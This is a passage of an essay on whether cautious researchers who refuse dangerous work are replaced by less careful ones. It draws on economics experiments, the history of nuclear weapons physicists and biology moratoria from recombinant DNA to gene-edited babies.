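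The researchers began by measuring each person's willingness to lie. A participant saw the result of a die roll and reported a number to somebody else, earning more for a higher number. If the other person trusted a false report, that person earned nothing and UNICEF lost the money to treat one child for malaria. Participants chose in advance what to report for each possible roll. The researchers classed 66 people as "immoral" because they lied at least once for gain and never against their own interest, and classed the other 174 as "moral".

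The participants then competed for jobs in markets of six people, over 15 rounds, by stating the wages they wanted. The job was to recommend one of ten options to a student on campus. Nine of the options earned the student one Swiss franc (CHF 1, about a dollar) and paid for a child's treatment. The tenth earned the student nothing and cancelled a treatment. In 12 of the 40 markets, workers had to recommend a good option. In the other 28, they had to recommend the bad one and state in writing that it would save the most children. After every round, participants saw photographs of the others in their market, along with each person's job and earnings.

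In the immoral markets, moral types applied for work 61.6% of the time, while immoral types applied 90.6% of the time. More than a fifth of the moral types never applied, compared with 4.3% of the immoral types. In any given round, immoral types were 26.6 percentage points more likely to have a job. In the neutral markets, almost everybody applied and the two types found work equally often, so the immoral types were not simply more eager to earn money.

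Immoral work paid about CHF 2.58 more per job than neutral work, for which pay settled at around CHF 2.90. The gap widened over the 15 rounds, even though people who refused the immoral work could see others earning high wages from it.

Workers did about 1.2 fewer jobs per round in an immoral market than in a neutral one, a fall of roughly a quarter. The immoral types made up 27.5% of the participants but, by the paper's estimates, did about 36% of the immoral jobs. Each job did the same expected harm whoever took it, so the shift toward immoral types added no harm, and abstention reduced the total.

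The estimates also imply that immoral types did about as many jobs in the immoral markets as in the neutral ones, so they took on hardly any of the work that others refused. A worker could do a second job in the same round, but its effort cost was CHF 5.50, compared with CHF 2.50 for the first, which probably left little profit even at the higher wage. Skilled researchers may be in a similar position, since each can hold only a limited number of posts. But a real employer can also recruit newcomers from elsewhere, which was not possible in these markets.

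Several days before the laboratory sessions, and before the researchers had mentioned morality, participants rated their willingness to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. The people whom the dice game later identified as immoral types were more willing than others to work for companies and industries that a separate group considered immoral. There was little difference for neutral ones. The ratings were not binding, but the participants who did more immoral work in the laboratory had also expressed more willingness to work in immoral industries.

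The researchers entered the project in a trial registry, as *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Brun, Schneider and Weber, 2020), three years after these sessions, so the entry is not evidence of what they had planned to test. They did preregister their next experiment.

### When refusing cannot stop the work

The closest test of the adverse-selection argument is a second experiment that Schneider and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 with 354 participants. Each market had four jobs per round, and simulated workers would do any of them for CHF 15, so refusing a job could not reduce the number done. Participants who took a job could also reduce the harm it did, at a cost to themselves.

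In the harmful job, workers first chose a false statement for the researchers to show to people in the United States, which said that gun violence is an uncommon cause of death among American minors. They then moved money from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns against gun violence, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for looser gun laws. Workers could move CHF 0.60, or give up CHF 0.20 of their own money to move only CHF 0.40. The simulated workers always moved the larger sum.

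Other markets offered a beneficial version of the job, in which the statement was true and money moved from the NRA to Everytown. Workers in these markets could give up CHF 0.20 to move CHF 0.60 instead of CHF 0.40. A third group of markets offered a neutral version. Anyone without one of these jobs earned money from a harmless task with LEGO bricks.

A worker who cared only about results would find the harmful and beneficial jobs equally attractive, because in both, CHF 0.20 bought a CHF 0.40 improvement in the balance between the two organisations. Refusing the harmful job could only leave the outcome unchanged or make it worse. But the moral types, whom the researchers identified with a similar dice game, still avoided the harmful job.

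| Job | Moral types who applied | Immoral types who applied | Immoral types' lead in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, 2017 | 61.6% | 90.6% | 26.6 points |
| Harmful gun job, 2023 | 79.4% | 96.8% | 21.5 points |
| Beneficial gun job, 2023 | 96.3% | 97.8% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| Neutral version, 2023 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 7.5 points (not significant) |

Moral types who applied for the harmful job asked for CHF 1.98 on average, compared with CHF 1.13 for immoral types. Over the last five rounds, the harmful job paid CHF 0.95, or 59% more than the beneficial one. One participant left a session for moral reasons and gave up substantial earnings, even though they knew that leaving would not affect the donations.

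Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to avoid being involved in immoral work, rather than to reduce the harm it does. This is evidence against the idea that careful people will join a dangerous field to make it safer. But taking the job in this study could save a charity only 20 centimes, and someone who would refuse a distasteful job at those stakes might still take one to prevent an epidemic. Most moral types also did apply for the harmful job at some wage.

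Moral types also did the job better from society's point of view. Across the harmful and beneficial versions, they paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for immoral types. This supports the claim that the people who replace abstainers take less care.

The difference in harm was small, however. If those two rates held in the harmful job, a moral type would shift the balance between the organisations by an average of CHF 1.04 and an immoral type by CHF 1.14. Under the break-even condition, refusing the job would then backfire only if the chance of being replaced by an immoral type were above about 92%. In this experiment somebody always filled the job, so refusing would backfire slightly. Immoral types made up 54% of the participants and did roughly 61% of the harmful jobs, and this overrepresentation would raise the average harm per job by less than 1%.

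The effect is small partly because workers could prevent at most a third of the harm. A researcher who decides whether to run an experiment has far more discretion, so the same difference in character could matter much more.

The researchers expected the harmful job to attract people who would behave worse in it. Instead, workers paid for the better outcome in about 34% of harmful jobs and 17% of beneficial ones. Schneider and colleagues offer three explanations, which they thought of only after seeing the result:

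- The harmful job paid more, so workers could better afford to give up CHF 0.20 (an income effect).
- Workers in the harmful job may have wanted to make up for it with a cheap good deed (moral cleansing).
- Workers in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done enough good (moral licensing).

The evidence favours the income effect. Workers paid for the better outcome more often when wages were higher. After the researchers controlled for wages, the gap between the jobs fell from 17 points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant. The experiment could not test moral cleansing or licensing.

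This result shows that the job itself can affect conduct more than selection does. Because it compares two kinds of job, it does not show that the people who took the harmful job were more careful than those who avoided it. All three explanations, though, depend on workers knowing that they are doing harm or good. A researcher who believes a pathogen cannot escape would see nothing to make up for and no reason to spend part of a high salary on extra precautions. Selection on risk estimates could therefore affect conduct more than selection on moral reluctance did here.

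### The replacement excuse

In these labour markets, the people who objected most tended to stay out. But the replacement excuse, that somebody else would do it anyway, can also persuade them to join in. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, tested how much harm this excuse causes. They note that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both used it, arguing that if Britain stopped its arms trade, someone else would supply the weapons.

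In the experiment, groups of five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously. Each trade earned money for the buyer and seller but cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades in a round earned the pair more than the donation was worth, but later trades earned less and less, down to a combined €0.20 for the last ones.

The markets differed in how many trades each person could make. With a limit of one or three, a trader who made fewer trades than allowed lowered the maximum number of trades in the market, and so could save a donation. Economists call such a trader "pivotal". In the unrestricted market, one buyer and one seller could make all 15 trades, so no single trader could lower the maximum by refusing.

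| Limit per trader | Trades made, as a share of the maximum | Traders who attempted the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 32% |
| None (all 15) | 99% | 83% |

Selection alone does not seem to explain the result in the unrestricted market. In principle, one unscrupulous buyer and one unscrupulous seller could have kept trading after everyone else had stopped, but 83% of the traders attempted the least profitable trades. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for €0.20.

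If only that 9% had been willing to make such trades in the market, the chance that a group of ten contained at least one willing buyer and one willing seller would be about 14%. This figure is rough, because people mind each further cancelled donation less than the one before, but it is far too low to explain why nearly every group made every trade.

Ziegler and colleagues tested selection directly by running additional unrestricted markets. They formed some groups entirely from people whose concern for the donations was close to the median, and told them so. Other groups combined the most and least concerned people. Trading was about as heavy in the similar groups as in the mixed ones, so removing the least scrupulous traders did not reduce trading.

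Beliefs about other people had a clearer effect. Traders expected more of the others to be active when there was no limit. Within the same kind of market, people who expected more activity were more likely to trade. This correlation could have arisen because people who want to trade like to think that others will too. So, for the version published in 2024, Ziegler and colleagues changed traders' beliefs by showing them selected information from earlier sessions. Traders who were led to expect more activity traded more.

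The excuse that others will trade anyway can be self-fulfilling, because if every reluctant trader believes it, they all trade. Participants predicted market activity fairly accurately, but after trading in the markets with a limit of three or no limit, they underestimated how much the typical participant cared about the donations. A scientist who sees colleagues compete for posts on a dangerous project could make the same mistake and take their applications as proof that they have no doubts.

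On average, participants in all three kinds of market rated cancelling a donation for €1 as somewhat inappropriate. Traders in the unrestricted market found it no more acceptable than the others did, so they were breaking a norm that they still held.

The experience also seems to have changed some people. When participants later made private decisions again, the value they put on a €1.50 donation had fallen by about €0.20 among those who had been in the markets with a limit of three or no limit, and by less than €0.07 among those who had only made repeated private decisions. A field could therefore gradually lower the standards of people who joined it with ordinary scruples.

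Ziegler and colleagues report that Falk, Neuber and Szech found support for the same reasoning in committee decisions in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In a 2014 paper with the same title, Falk and Szech found that almost a third of their subjects would pay to make it less clear that an immoral outcome depended on them.

Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* that, without a social norm that classed a selfish act as immoral, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. When there was such a norm, people did not use this excuse. In the version published in 2023, Bartling and Özdemir wrote more cautiously that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

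That caution seems right, since participants in the vaccine experiment made the trades even though they disapproved of them. Perhaps "somewhat inappropriate" is too mild a judgement to stop people who can earn money in private. When research involves a new hazard, people often agree even less about what is inappropriate.

### How selection and the excuse differ

Selection makes a field worse by changing who works there. The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway can make a field worse even when its staff are much like others in their profession, because people with ordinary scruples do things they would refuse to do if the outcome depended on them. A survey of the staff's values might detect selection but miss the effect of the excuse.

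The experiments give conflicting evidence about which matters more. In the gun experiment, refusing could not stop the work either, yet a fifth of the moral types' decisions were refusals. In the unrestricted vaccine market, 72% of the traders with above-average scruples attempted the least profitable trades at least once. Visibility may explain part of the difference, because everyone in a gun market could see the participants' photographs and jobs, while the vaccine traders were anonymous. The gun job also required workers to pass on a false statement themselves. Taking a job in a controversial laboratory is more like the gun experiment, because friends and colleagues will know about it, but few outsiders ever learn who made many of the decisions inside the laboratory, so those are more like the vaccine trades.

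Moral types were less likely to refuse the harmful job in the 2023 experiment, where refusing could not reduce the number of jobs, than in the 2017 experiment, where it could. This fits the explanation that some of them accepted the excuse that refusing would make no difference, but the experiments also differed in their causes, wages and alternative jobs.

The distinction affects what a reluctant researcher can achieve by staying. If she keeps her standards, her field gains the difference between her work and her replacement's. If she reasons that somebody else would cut the same corners, she may do much the same as the replacement would have done. Moral types in the gun experiment fell in between. They paid for the better outcome more than twice as often as immoral types, but they usually kept the money.

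## Nuclear weapons: scientists who refused, left or stayed

Between 1939 and 1954, physicists faced choices like George's, first over the atomic bomb and then over the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Some withheld results or refused to join, at least one left, and others stayed and objected. Their memoirs and the official papers often show who did the work instead and whether the work changed.

### Withholding fission results

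The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep dangerous results out of print without stopping the research. In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris in February 1939 that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested secrecy to him.

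In March, Joliot's group published the finding that fission releases neutrons. Physicists at Columbia, including Fermi and Szilard, had found the same thing and agreed to hold back their papers. Szilard's circle then proposed that journals should receive papers on fission, to establish who had made each discovery, but delay printing them. Leading British physicists, a group in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr all agreed to cooperate. Joliot refused, and in April his group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

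The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, expected rivals to publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. His group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. A news service had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced the March result before the French. Like Bohr and Fermi, the French thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

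Any one group could end the silence by publishing, so this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The April paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart says Szilard's effort "failed disastrously", but Columbia had found the neutrons independently, so other laboratories would probably have done so eventually. Silence would have delayed them, perhaps considerably, since only Paris and Columbia were then doing experiments of this kind.

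A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he kept the result secret at the request of George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough. In the summer of 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

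The physicists who withheld these results continued their research, so secrecy did not slow the American work. But it kept a measurement from others, and Germany failed to produce an equivalent one despite having capable physicists.

### Refusal and dissent during the war

Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission, turned down an invitation in 1943 to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. She said she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Her nephew Otto Frisch did go, but not as her replacement. By the time she refused, the project could do without her. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had already worked out in 1940 that it was possible to isolate enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions readily, for a bomb.

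Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, joined Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

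His departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested its first bomb the following July. Explaining his reasons might have influenced colleagues, but the laboratory's intelligence chief forbade him to discuss them. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The intelligence chief had also produced a file of spying allegations against him, which he refuted.

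Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He considered these scientists a conscientious minority, and believed that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, one more resignation would have had little effect on how scrupulous the laboratory's scientists were on average.

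In an obituary in *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. But nobody recorded the physicists who never applied or who chose radar research instead. If there were many, the staff may have been unusually willing from the start, and adverse selection may have occurred even though almost nobody resigned. The other cases here have the same limitation, because they mostly involve famous people whose decisions others noticed.

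Szilard stayed and objected from inside the project. He had helped to start it by writing the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939, and he was chief physicist at its Chicago laboratory from 1942 to 1946, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In June 1945 a committee there under James Franck issued the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site before using it on a city. In July about 70 Chicago scientists signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused to surrender.

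Neither document stopped the bombing, and the petition did not reach Truman in time. A panel of senior scientists, including Fermi and the Los Alamos director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the project by then, so its staff could no longer delay the bomb by stopping work.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

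A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in heavy forms of hydrogen, and its power has no theoretical limit. The physicist Edward Teller had pursued the idea since the early 1940s. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, he and others called for a crash programme to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, consulted its committee of scientific advisers, which Oppenheimer chaired.

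All eight members at the General Advisory Committee (1949) meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that nobody should ever build it and warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned it just as strongly, but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

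The committee's majority argued that American restraint would not be a mistake even if the Soviet Union built the bomb. They said that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation.

In the same report, the advisers recommended more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield and studies of how to produce more nuclear material. Their restraint over one weapon may therefore have moved some effort to other weapons.

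Truman rejected the advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

### Teller's recruits

Teller had already tried to recruit Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, Bethe says he had "the greatest misgivings" when Teller asked him in October 1949 to return full-time. The two men visited Oppenheimer in Princeton, and Teller concluded that Oppenheimer had discouraged Bethe. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe said he had made up his own mind and could not tell where Oppenheimer stood. When the advisory committee asked Bethe whether the bomb was feasible, he volunteered that nobody should build it.

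Few other established physicists joined full-time. Kenneth Ford, who joined as a young physicist, names only Teller, John Wheeler and Lothar Nordheim as senior full-time recruits in an account hosted by the National Security Archive. The rest of the team were existing Los Alamos staff and a few young physicists, with Fermi, John von Neumann and, later, Bethe as consultants. Ford joined partly to follow Wheeler, his mentor. If it was common for students to follow their mentors, each professor who refused also kept some students away.

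Los Alamos still filled its posts, though the scientists who abstained left it with a more junior team. According to Bethe, its theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, because universities had trained so many physicists since the war.

There is some evidence that the staff were also keener on the project than the physicists who stayed away. When Bethe visited around 1 April 1950 and defended the advisory committee's position, he met "almost universal hostility" from staff who seemed enthusiastic about the work. This could reflect selection, but the staff may also have become enthusiastic after they started (belief adaptation). Bethe, however, believed that most of the scientists who worked on the bomb did so with heavy hearts.

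Whether the refusals delayed the bomb became a political question. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there had been no delay, because there was no clear technical plan to follow in January 1950. That year Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, found that Teller's group had made errors in its 1946 calculations and that the design would need an enormous amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. Ulam and Fermi later found more problems. Ulam and Teller did not find a workable design until early 1951.

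Bethe was defending his colleagues and his former laboratory, so he was not a neutral witness. But the long search for a design supports his claim that the project lacked an idea rather than staff. It is harder to know whether some of the senior physicists who stayed away would have found that idea sooner.

### Bethe's return

Bethe began working on the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1950, at the urging of the laboratory's leaders. He hoped to prove that it was impossible, which would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer. He was pleased when Ulam's calculations suggested that the existing design would not work. Once a new design ended this hope, he helped to build the bomb because he thought that a country in a race must try to win it.

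Garwin and von Hippel's *In Memoriam* (2005) quotes Bethe's later explanation for his work: "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would". Bethe added that he had thought he might be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos, but sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". His first reason is the replacement excuse, but his hope of working for disarmament also gave him a reason to think it was better for him to be there than someone else.

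There is little sign that Bethe restrained the bomb's development. Garwin and von Hippel say that he led the theoretical work on it after the 1951 breakthrough. He also lent the project his credibility. According to the 1982 interview, Teller asked him to present the new design to the government's advisers because Oppenheimer and Rabi would find him more persuasive, although Bethe's own article, also published in 1982, says that Teller gave the main presentation. Unlike Williams's George, who would work half-heartedly, Bethe worked on the bomb as well as he could. A reluctant expert who does his best may advance a dangerous project more than a willing but less able replacement would.

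His influence for disarmament came later. In 1957 he persuaded the White House to study a ban on nuclear tests, and he chaired the study panel. This work contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests. He was already a leading weapons scientist when he refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, though his later work on it may have given him more authority.

The advisory committee also changed its position once it saw the new design. Bethe cites Oppenheimer's testimony that the committee would never have opposed the project if that design had been proposed in 1949. This is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that nobody should ever build the bomb. Their opposition may have depended more on technical doubts than their moral language suggested.

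### Oppenheimer's clearance

Cautious people can also lose influence because others remove them. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, without which he could not advise on secret work. *The Oppenheimer Case*, an essay on the transcript, describes long discussions of how much he had shaped his colleagues' attitudes and whether his disagreements had hampered development of the hydrogen bomb. The commission withdrew his clearance that June.

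The commission's official reasons for denying Oppenheimer a security clearance concerned his character and associations, not his advice on the hydrogen bomb. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, deliberately left the hydrogen bomb dispute out of the statement to avoid alienating other scientists. Strauss apparently feared that they would leave if the commission openly punished cautious advice.

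Oppenheimer's removal came too late to affect the development of the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in November 1952. It could have affected later decisions by depriving the government of his advice or discouraging others from speaking out. It did not silence everyone, since Bethe testified for Oppenheimer and still went on to advise the White House.

### How far others could replace them

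Los Alamos could replace most individuals, though not always with people it would have chosen. In 1944 Teller declined to lead detailed calculations for the atomic bomb because he preferred to work on his own ideas. Bethe writes that this was partly why the laboratory brought in British scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Teller had not refused out of caution, and nobody could have predicted the result, but the case suggests that a replacement may do harm that has nothing to do with how carefully he works.

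A mass departure was much harder to make up for. After the war, the theoretical division shrank from more than 30 scientists to eight in 1946, and production of atomic bombs also fell sharply. Most of the scientists left to teach, study or do open research, not because they feared the weapons. Their departure still shows that losing many skilled people can slow a state project. The work recovered as new graduates arrived and some wartime staff returned because talks with the Soviet Union had failed.

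The hydrogen bomb project depended on hard-to-replace experts such as Teller and Ulam only until they found a workable design. Teller left Los Alamos in September 1951 after disputes over its management and timetable, but the laboratory still completed the first test on schedule. A physicist who wanted to slow the project by leaving would have had to leave before the breakthrough, without knowing who would make it. Ulam had his part of the idea while studying atomic weapons, so avoiding hydrogen bomb research would not necessarily have kept his idea out of the project.

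Another country could also do the work. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the American test. Bethe was unsure whether the Soviets would have built one if the United States had announced that it would not, but he thought they had no choice once the Americans decided to go ahead. If he was right, the American programme helped to bring about the Soviet competition that people used to justify it.

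In 1995, aged 88, Bethe called on scientists in every country to stop developing and making nuclear weapons, and said that individuals could still influence events by "withholding their skills". A scientist who refuses alone can be replaced, but Bethe's appeal also asked the possible replacements to refuse.

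## Biology: moratoria, and researchers who went ahead

Biologists have tried several times to stop dangerous work as a group rather than individually, with very different outcomes. These efforts covered recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), experiments that make pathogens spread more easily, editing human embryos to produce babies, and mirror life (hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones).

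| Episode | Who held back | Alone or together | Who went ahead | Were they less careful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The field's leaders | Together, for seven months | Nobody during the pause | A few broke the later rules |
| More transmissible pathogens, since 2012 | The researchers themselves, then the US government | Together, then by order | Mostly the same laboratories, once the pauses ended | No sign that the staff changed |
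| Edited babies, since 2015 | Most leading genome-editing scientists | Together, with no enforcement | He Jiankui in 2018, and later some companies | He was; the companies are untested |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Most of those who had worked towards it | Together | Nobody known to be making an organism, though some build components | Unknown |

### Recombinant DNA

The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg at first held back alone. In 1971 his group planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment because other scientists feared that the bacteria could escape and infect laboratory workers. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simpler way to splice genes, which many laboratories could copy. Gene splicing kept spreading despite Berg's decision, but Cohen and Boyer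 did not do the experiment he had postponed, since they used bacterial DNA rather than DNA from a tumour virus.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg then convened seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, including James Watson and David Baltimore. Their open letter, which *Science* printed that July, asked colleagues everywhere to defer certain experiments until an international conference had considered the hazards. Cohen and Boyer also signed it. The signatories admitted that the danger was potential, not demonstrated, and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments from ever happening. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed".

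The pause was easy to comply with for several reasons. The people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments, so nobody could accuse them of holding rivals back. The pause covered only some kinds of work and lasted about seven months, so an ambitious scientist lost little by waiting. Most laboratories also depended on public grants, and a researcher who defied the field's leaders would have had to face them later as referees.

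About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Nearly all accepted that every experiment had to be designed with containment in mind. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out the principles under which most work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more hazardous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules in June 1976.

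The participants did not all share Berg's caution. The historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the group began to settle on guidelines only when the lawyers brought up liability. Watson had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause. For preventing adverse selection, the strongest feature of the Asilomar approach was probably that its rules applied to worried and unworried scientists alike. The worried ones therefore had little reason to leave, and the others could not gain much by staying.

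Researchers broke the rules later, when they had more to gain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again. In 1978 a rival group from Harvard took its work on human insulin to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because American rules required more containment than Harvard could provide. Genentech, a new company, won the race with chemically made DNA, which was exempt from the strictest rules.

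None of these people had taken the place of a cautious colleague who left. The San Francisco team cut corners because it was in a race, like the competitors in *Racing to the Precipice*. The Harvard group went overseas for more containment, whereas people usually fear that research will move abroad for less. A worse case followed in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his own university's approval. The rules did not stop him, but as punishment he lost his department chairmanship and some of his federal grants.

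### Pathogens that spread more easily

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The NIH had funded both projects. That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked journals to leave out key details. The following March it backed publication of revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

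In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to a year. Their critics were alarmed by the work, but the researchers thought it was safe and valuable, and wanted time to explain why. The volume of work fell for a year, but nobody less careful entered the field, and the same laboratories led it after the pause as before.

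#### How far apart the estimates were

People inside and outside the field disagreed widely about the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of this research in one high-containment laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate at least three million times lower than theirs.

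Fouchier's confidence may have come from years of work without an accident, and he had a career to defend, so his case does not clearly show that risky work goes to the person who thinks it safest. He was also estimating something slightly different. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accident records from other laboratories, while Fouchier allowed for his own staff's vaccinations, training and other precautions. His trust in those precautions may have made him a poor judge of the risk of the whole field, but it did not necessarily make him careless in his own laboratory.

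Some of the disagreement was about values, so more data would not have brought everyone to the same side. Founding members of the advisory board recall in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that well-informed people on the two sides often could not agree because weighing risks against benefits involves value judgments.

#### Government pauses

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research (work that gives a pathogen new abilities) that might make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause affected about 20 projects, though the NIH let roughly half continue. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such work. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's projects passed that review and had approval to resume by 2019, so even after five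 years their field had not passed to other researchers.

There is little evidence that the halted projects moved abroad. Flu work of this kind needs expensive laboratories and rare skills, and it yields nothing to sell, so a private funder has little reason to take it over. But standards differ between countries, and a project that did move might well have ended up in a less protected laboratory. Ralph Baric, a leading American coronavirus researcher, said in 2021 that Chinese laboratories had done much of their work on bat coronaviruses at a lower level of containment than his own laboratory used. Some of that work, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, had American funding, and officials had decided that the pause did not cover it, so it was not a case of halted research moving abroad.

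The present policy goes much further. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop or review "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the NIH began suspending grants. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that they will stay suspended. The full policy, dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026), bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment at home or abroad. It could apply to any biological agent, not only those on a fixed list, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). An independent body reviews borderline projects, and offenders can lose federal support for up to five years. The policy should take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's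 *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

Long-standing critics of the research are divided over the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes both the bans and the decision to put responsibility on the scientists who lead each project. Lipsitch, who has spent years asking for tighter control, thinks the policy is worded so vaguely that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, says its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

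If Gronvall is right about the effect, the policy could itself produce some adverse selection. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so a ban that covers antibody studies of the disease burdens researchers whose work endangers few outsiders. When nobody can tell in advance what the rules forbid, scientists who are scrupulous about rules may give up first, while bolder colleagues describe their projects in safer words. Nobody has yet measured this. The policy does limit how easily other researchers can replace those who stop, because it covers American money spent abroad and requires institutions to monitor some of their privately funded work. But a general ban on private projects would need an act of Congress.

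### Edited embryos

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it fairly cheap to alter a human embryo. A child born from an altered embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In December of that year the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an altered embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the use. They said laboratory research on embryos could continue.

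This collective restraint had a weaker basis than the 1974 pause. The summit set no date for a decision and named nobody to make it. Its statement had no legal force, and its conditions were open to interpretation. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, which someone reading hastily could take as encouragement.

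He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained in the United States and founded a gene-sequencing company, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child, also from an edited embryo, was born the next year.

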